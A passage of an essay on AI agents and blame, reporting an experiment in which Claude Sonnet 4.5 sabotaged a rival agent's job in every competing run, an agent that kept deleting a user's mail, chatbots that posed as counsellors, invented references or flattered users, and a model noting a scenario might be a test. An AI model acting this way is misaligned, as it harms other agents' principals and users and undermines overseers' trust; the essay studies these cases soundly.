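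Whether models interfered depended heavily on how the system presented the opportunity. In the main experiment, no model interfered when the list of available actions left out the rival's job, even though the models had the necessary tool. When the list included the action and its payoff, and the copies were competing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs. It had the same authority in both conditions, so its lack of authority can't explain why it didn't interfere in the first.

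Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs between them, though in 20 of those runs the tempting action was not on the list, which slightly weakens the result. About 88% of their refusals mentioned harm or unfairness to the other agent, and only about 28% mentioned whose job it was.

Unfairness is a good reason not to sabotage a colleague, and many people would prefer a machine that identified it first, but it doesn't cover every case in which authority matters. Suppose the care-home robot finds what appears to be an improvement to the night nurse's medicine schedule. Nobody seems likely to suffer, so a robot that checked only for harm and unfairness might go ahead. The nurse would object that the schedule is hers to change, because she answers for it and may have information the robot lacks. Kanchi's evidence suggests that these two models might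 not have identified that reason unprompted.

The evidence is thin, though. A keyword search identified the refusals, with spot checks by hand, and a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behavior. Opus 5.5's output also sometimes mentioned that the scenario might be a test. Some conditions had only ten runs, so finding no interference in them is compatible with a true rate as high as about 26%. Kanchi could test the explanation by removing the harm and keeping the lack of authority. If the models then began to interfere, the harm would have been what prevented them from interfering before.

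### Keeping the words and changing the reason

The same method could show whether a machine responds to the reason behind an objection. The nurse could say, "We don't do that before lunch," in the same tone to two copies of the robot in different homes. The rule is in force in one home, but the residents of the other voted last week to drop it, and each copy could check whether the rule still applies. The first should switch the snooker off, and the second should tell her about the vote. The experimenters would then keep the rule fixed and change the delivery. The robot should respond the same way whether the nurse is polite or furious, and whether or not she adds an impressive but irrelevant reference to the fire regulations.

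A harder test would remove the reason but leave the rule posted. Suppose the nurse explains that the television stays on its usual channel because Mrs Hall sleeps badly and dozes in the lounge until noon, and sport wakes her. One morning Mrs Hall is away at her daughter's. A robot that had learned only the order would still refuse to put the snooker on. One that had also learned the reason should at least notice that it no longer applies and ask the nurse whether the rule does. If another light sleeper moved in and dozed in the library, that robot should be careful about noise there too, even though nobody had ever objected to anything it did in that room.

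In each case, the experimenters should record what the robot does as well as what it says, and ask some copies for a judgement while others do the job. Mythos 5 would have passed a test of questions alone. The experimenters should also make the right response harder to choose, for example by having six snooker fans waiting, since a machine that acts on a reason only when nothing else is at stake hardly counts as responding to it. Ideally, the situations would come from ordinary work, where nothing suggests a test.

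MINT Research Lab, Lazar's group, observes that it is easier to show incompetence than to prove competence. One clear failure, such as giving way to the invented fire regulation, shows that a robot can respond to something other than the reason behind an objection. A success could always have another explanation, so confidence has to build slowly, as the robot keeps distinguishing good objections from bad ones even as they grow stranger.

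## Does a machine's response to objections change who is blamed?

If the care-home robot that brought a resident somebody else's tablets answers the nurse's objection as well as anyone could, the resident's family may blame the manufacturer less. Psychologists can test whether people react that way, but not whether they should. A good apology might make a family or a jury more lenient without changing what the manufacturer knew or could have done.

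### Whom people blame

People will blame even very simple machines. Sytsma (2021), in *Crossed Wires*, ran six studies with 1,492 participants on a case that the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe had devised. In it, a machine short-circuits if two wires touch its battery at the same time. One wire belongs on the battery and the other doesn't, but one day both touch it. Participants tended to say that the wire that didn't belong there was responsible and to blame.

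Sytsma concludes that they were using these words in a broadly normative sense, to pick out what had departed from the way things should go, but not in a distinctively moral one. When the family says the robot is to blame for the tablets, they may likewise mean only that the robot is where things went wrong. Surveys in which people blame machines are therefore weak evidence that machines can be morally responsible.

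*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) suggests that people also judge machines by different standards from the humans behind them. In three studies with 1,153 participants, people blamed designers and users more when they considered the harm serious or unfair, but these judgments had little or no effect on how much they blamed the AI. Their reactions to the AI depended mainly on whether they thought blaming it was appropriate at all.

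A robot's account of its conduct can soften people's criticism of it. In *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, Malle and Phillips ran three experiments with 3,596 participants on robots that had to break one norm to keep another. A justification, which named the norms and values that the action upheld, reduced disapproval and restored trust more than an explanation of why the robot acted. It did so even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. They still blamed it for that choice but credited it with the ability to make trustworthy decisions in general.

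These results concern the robot, but the family also has to judge the manufacturer. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people assign blame when the law doesn't allow them to assign it to the machine. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each in two of four invented cases. The cases involved a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney problems, a leaked manuscript, and business files that an AI system deleted. The jurors divided 100% of the legal fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100% again among the other three.

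Among the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks in both cases, 36% gave the AI some fault at least once. Few did so for the weight-loss plan (10%) or the kidnapping (16%), but many did for the deleted files (37%) and the manuscript (40%). The fault they assigned to the AI correlated only weakly with how far they thought AI systems can plan and control themselves (0.12) or feel (0.11).

Three jurors in the manuscript case started with identical figures and then did quite different things with the AI's 15%.

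| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A transferred the AI's whole share to the company. Juror B scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, so the company's became 40 ÷ 85, or 47%. Juror C lowered the company's share and raised the victim's from 10% to 25%. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's own share of the fault, Juror C's revision would reduce the award from $90,000 to $75,000.

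Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the AI's share of the blame ends up with someone other than the company. Blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments (73%) in which jurors had blamed the AI. That figure includes people like Juror B, who kept everyone's relative shares the same. Measured against proportional shares, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). It went to the user alone in 13, the victim alone in 10, and both in three.

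Even the 27% may include some ordinary inconsistency, since people who divide the same blame twice won't always give the same numbers. A control group that could blame the AI both times would show how much of the change came from removing the AI as an option. But some jurors clearly treated the AI as a substitute for the company. One assigned it 65% of the fault for the deleted files, because it had not checked with anyone first, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another reasoned that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

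An existing legal rule for employees would prevent this. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the shares, and the 64% total passed the 60% threshold at which the employer could have to pay the whole award. If courts treated AI systems as employees in this respect, Juror A's answer would be the rule.

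Nguyen and colleagues propose a different remedy, under which a victim could collect full compensation from either a careless company or a careless user. This would help when blame moves to a user who can't pay, but not when it moves only to the victim. The experiment showed little sign that jurors who knew about such a rule would invent some fault in a rich company, as critics might worry. After learning about rules with sharp financial thresholds, jurors moved their findings across a threshold in 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had not learned about them.

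People may also blame a company more when a machine's conduct looks deliberate. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about 11 scenarios in which a chatbot manipulated its user. When the chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight the model and two the user, while two blamed nobody. When it supported an answer with references that seemed invented, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. When it flattered the user excessively, six blamed the user for being taken in. One participant thought the company's disclaimer put it in a "grey area".

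The sample was small and young, and the interviewers suggested the model, the company and the user as possible answers. Still, the pattern makes sense, because posing as a counsellor looks like something a company designed or at least allowed, while inventing a reference looks like a malfunction. A chatbot's apology could therefore increase or reduce the blame placed on its maker, depending on whether people see it as the model accepting responsibility or as a script from the company.

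None of these experiments shows that an apologetic or responsive machine shifts blame away from its maker. Malle and Phillips varied the robot's reply, but their conclusions are about the robot, not its maker. The mock jurors judged the company, but the experiment did not vary how the AI replied to a complaint. *Blaming Humans and Machines* comes closest. It found that people blamed developers equally whether or not the AI was explainable, but an AI system can be explainable without responding to objections.

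A direct test would give people the same story about the tablets with different endings, in which the robot says nothing, apologises, justifies itself or puts things right. Participants should rate the robot, the manufacturer, the home and the nurse on separate scales. If they had to divide 100% among them, any blame for the robot would reduce somebody else's share, but blame is not a fixed quantity. In other experiments, people blamed a machine more when researchers described it as an autonomous robot, but they blamed the humans responsible for its safe operation about as much either way. The researchers would need about 390 people for each ending to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference on a 100-point scale, if ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points.

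### The nearest human

Blame for an accident with an automated system can also fall on its human operator, even if the operator had little control. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator may similarly absorb the blame and so protect the system and the company that made it.

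In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme on her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, but Uber had switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking and given her the tedious job of watching a car that seldom required her to intervene. Federal investigators criticised the company's safety culture as well as her inattention.

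A machine that responds to objections could make this problem worse, because each way of correcting it gives the people nearby another chance to prevent harm, and so another way to be at fault. Nobody can reproach the nurse for failing to correct a care-home robot that ignores everybody, but if the robot stops whenever she tells it to, the manufacturer can ask why she didn't do so. Similarly, after Summer Yue's agent kept deleting her mail, commenters told her that she should have sent the word "stop" by itself.

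That criticism is sometimes fair. A nurse who watches the robot hand over the wrong tablets and says nothing has failed the resident. But she is to blame only if she could see what was happening, knew how to intervene, and had time to do so. If she was looking after three other residents, the robot's ability to respond to objections helped neither her nor the resident. A manufacturer that relies on staff to catch mistakes should have to show that staff can realistically do so.

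### What a complaint does to the people behind the machine

Objections also affect people who were not at the accident. Matthias based the responsibility gap on the claim that nobody could have predicted what a learning machine would do. That may be true of the first mistake, but once the nurse reports it to the manufacturer, the manufacturer has notice, meaning it has learned from a complaint or report about a problem it can act on.

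Suppose robots of the same model make this mistake once a week across all the homes that use them. A home reports the first case on the day it happens, and the manufacturer takes ten weeks to repair the label reader. By then, the robots will have repeated the mistake about ten times. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen the first one, but the manufacturer knew about the fault when the others happened. Whether it deserves blame for those ten depends on how quickly it could have fixed the reader and whether it told the homes to keep the robots away from medicines in the meantime.

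A complaint gives this kind of notice only if it reaches someone with the power to act, early enough to prevent the next harm, and identifies the problem well enough for that person to investigate. A manufacturer can learn almost nothing from "Your robot is useless." A mistaken complaint can still give notice, because a credible report of wrong tablets is a reason to investigate. If the company investigates and finds that the doctor had changed the prescription, it has done what the complaint required.

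The mock-juror experiment offers some evidence that ordinary people judge knowledge in a similar way. Nguyen and colleagues used the Path Model of Blame, which holds that people blame someone for an unintended harm according to whether that person contributed to it, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. When the model ranked one party above another, jurors gave the higher-ranked party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares of fault at random. A warning should raise a party's rank, because people can more easily prevent a harm they know about. One juror put half the fault for the deleted files on the victim, who had ignored two emails recommending backups. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer that ignored two reports of wrong tablets should receive more blame than one that had received no reports.

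### Notices to driverless cars

California has created a formal way to tell a company that its machine has broken a rule. A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat to ticket, so AB 1777, a state law passed in 2024, lets police officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer instead. This power took effect on 1 July 2026, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*, although the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the date as 1 January.

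According to the Assembly's overview, the notice records the alleged violation, the number plate, the time and the place, and confirms that the car was driving itself. The manufacturer has 72 hours to give the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), or 24 hours if the officer judged that the car was putting people in clear danger. The DMV can then request video of the incident and data on the car's speed, braking and steering.

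The rules specify no penalty for a notice, and according to the overview, it is unclear what the DMV may do after receiving one. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV might hear about a violation only from the company whose car committed it. But a notice leaves the company with a dated record of what its car did. If another of its cars later hurt somebody by doing the same thing, the company would find it hard to argue that it didn't know about the problem.

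Sending the notice to the manufacturer can also improve more than ticketing a human does, because the manufacturer can change the software in every car it runs, while a fine may make only the driver who pays it more careful. A manufacturer's failure to act on a notice is also more serious than a driver's, because it leaves the same fault in the whole fleet.

A single notice carries no penalty, but the DMV can evidently act on a pattern of misconduct. Until April 2026, it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, which it rarely did. New regulations let it reduce a company's fleet, its hours or the roads it may use. On 17 November 2026, the DMV banned Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*), after incidents in which the cars drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California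 DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

Notice also depends on the company being reachable. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes each time. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor himself eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive. Since July 2026, companies have had to provide a dedicated line on which staff who know the car's situation answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, so a company can't avoid learning about a problem by being hard to reach.

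A company's response can matter more than its machine's. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then drove on and dragged her 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before it showed the dragging. An apology from the car would not have helped with that accusation, because it concerned the company's own conduct.

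### The school buses

Waymo's record with school buses shows what can happen after a company learns of a problem. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, began investigating after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo robotaxi driving round a stopped bus. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software in all affected cars by 17 November 2025, and filed a formal recall on 10 December.

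The recall covered 3,067 cars, according to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026). Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) explains that the fault could make a car pass a bus after first slowing down or stopping. Because the cars could begin to respond correctly before passing, the fault was not simply a failure to see the buses.

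In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the update had been adequate and what had caused the incidents that followed it. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo said the repair was complete. Schools in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta reported six, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

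Most of the incidents could have come after the update even if it worked. Suppose a fleet passed 10 buses in the two months before an update and 12 in the year after it. Most incidents would have followed the update, but the monthly rate would have fallen from five to one. More people may also have been watching for violations once they were in the news. Waymo's clean record since March is some evidence of improvement, though a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation and the police pursue it. NHTSA would need to compare the number of incidents per school bus encountered before and after each software change.

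Blame depends more on when Waymo knew about the fault than on how often it occurred. Before the Atlanta video and the first reports from schools, Waymo might have been able to say it didn't know its cars would stop and then drive on too soon. After the recall it could not say this, because it had described the fault itself. It could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, for instance by testing the update thoroughly and watching for further incidents. NHTSA's inquiry may help settle that question, but the agency has not yet made a finding.

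The useful signals in this sequence were videos and reports that reached the company and the regulator. Nothing depended on the cars responding to an objection, and a parent who shouted at one would have changed nothing. The school bus case therefore supports the view that people must answer for machines, but it is little evidence about whether a more responsive machine could share the responsibility.

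### Warning signs in chats

A chatbot company may receive a warning even if nobody complains. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California over his conversations with ChatGPT. They allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that the company's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted anyone. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death, argued that he had misused the product, and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

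These are the two sides' claims, not findings, but they disagree about how the system's responses affect the company's responsibility. The parents argue that the flags gave the company knowledge that obliged it to act. OpenAI cites the chatbot's replies in its defence. The replies count in the company's favour if they were an adequate response to the danger, but if they were inadequate, more than 100 of them suggest that the system repeatedly detected a danger it was failing to prevent.

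The case differs from Waymo's in several ways. A teenager who writes about harming himself is usually not telling the chatbot that it has broken a norm, so his messages give notice of a danger but are not signals of deviation. Waymo's engineers knew about the school buses, whereas perhaps no OpenAI employee read the teenager's flagged messages while he was alive. Chatbot companies also handle an enormous number of conversations, and people mention suicide in song lyrics, school essays and jokes, so one flag is weak evidence of an emergency. Hundreds from the same account are much stronger evidence.

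A chatbot company also has less freedom in how it responds to such a warning. Waymo could keep its cars away from school routes with little harm to anyone, but a chatbot company that called the police over every flag would violate many people's privacy and might discourage the most vulnerable from talking at all. The warning still creates a duty to respond proportionately, for example by passing a conversation with repeated flags to a trained person. A proportionate response is harder to define for a chatbot than for a car that drives past stopped buses.

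### Does a machine that listens make its maker more responsible or less?

A manufacturer could argue that it should get less blame if its robot responds to objections, because it took a precaution that a careless competitor would have left out and gave staff a way to stop harm as it happens. But a manufacturer whose robot detects complaints can also learn about faults more easily, so it has less excuse for letting them continue.

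Both arguments can be right, because they mostly apply at different times. A robot that responds to objections is evidence that its manufacturer took care before the first mistake. Once someone has complained, the manufacturer's responsibility for the next mistake depends on how the robot responded to the complaint.

| What the robot does with the nurse's complaint | What the manufacturer learns | Responsibility for the next mistake |
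|---|---|---|
| Cannot register it | Nothing, unless the home writes | Depends on whether the manufacturer should have provided a way to complain |
| Apologises and changes nothing | Nothing | Greater, if staff trusted the apology and reported the fault to nobody |
| Corrects itself and tells nobody | Nothing | Less in this home, but not in others where the fault remains |
| Corrects itself and reports the fault | What went wrong and when | Greater from that day, unless the manufacturer acts |

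The robot that apologises and changes nothing is the worst of these for the residents. Its apology may reasonably lead the nurse to think she has dealt with the problem, when she might otherwise have called the manufacturer. A polite machine can in this way prevent complaints that would have alerted somebody to a fault.

The last row seems to give manufacturers a reason to prefer robots that report nothing. If only actual knowledge counted, a company could avoid blame by not finding out about mistakes. The usual remedy is to hold people responsible for what they should have known, too. A company that sells a robot for medicine rounds should expect mistakes and arrange to hear about them, much as California now requires robotaxi companies to answer emergency calls. By that standard, making the robot unable to receive complaints would itself be a fault.

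Evidence could settle part of the disagreement. The claim that responding to objections lessens responsibility would gain support if robots that take corrections caused less repeated harm than similar robots that don't, in homes with equally busy staff. If the rates were the same, the feature might be polite but would not reduce repeated harm. To support the claim that responding to objections increases responsibility, dated records in each case would have to show that a complaint reached someone who could have prevented the next harm, and how long that person had to do it.

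Records can't settle what counts as a company knowing about a complaint. The law usually treats what an employee learns at work as something the employer knows, even if the employee never passes it on. If courts applied the same rule to software, the manufacturer would have notice as soon as the nurse told the robot about the tablets, and OpenAI would have had it as soon as its software flagged a message. If courts required a human to have read the complaint, a company could collect thousands of them and still say it knew nothing. The company chose to let a machine receive its complaints, and the nurse had every reason to think she had told somebody. Those are reasons to prefer the first rule, though it may seem harsh on a company whose software misinterpreted the complaint.
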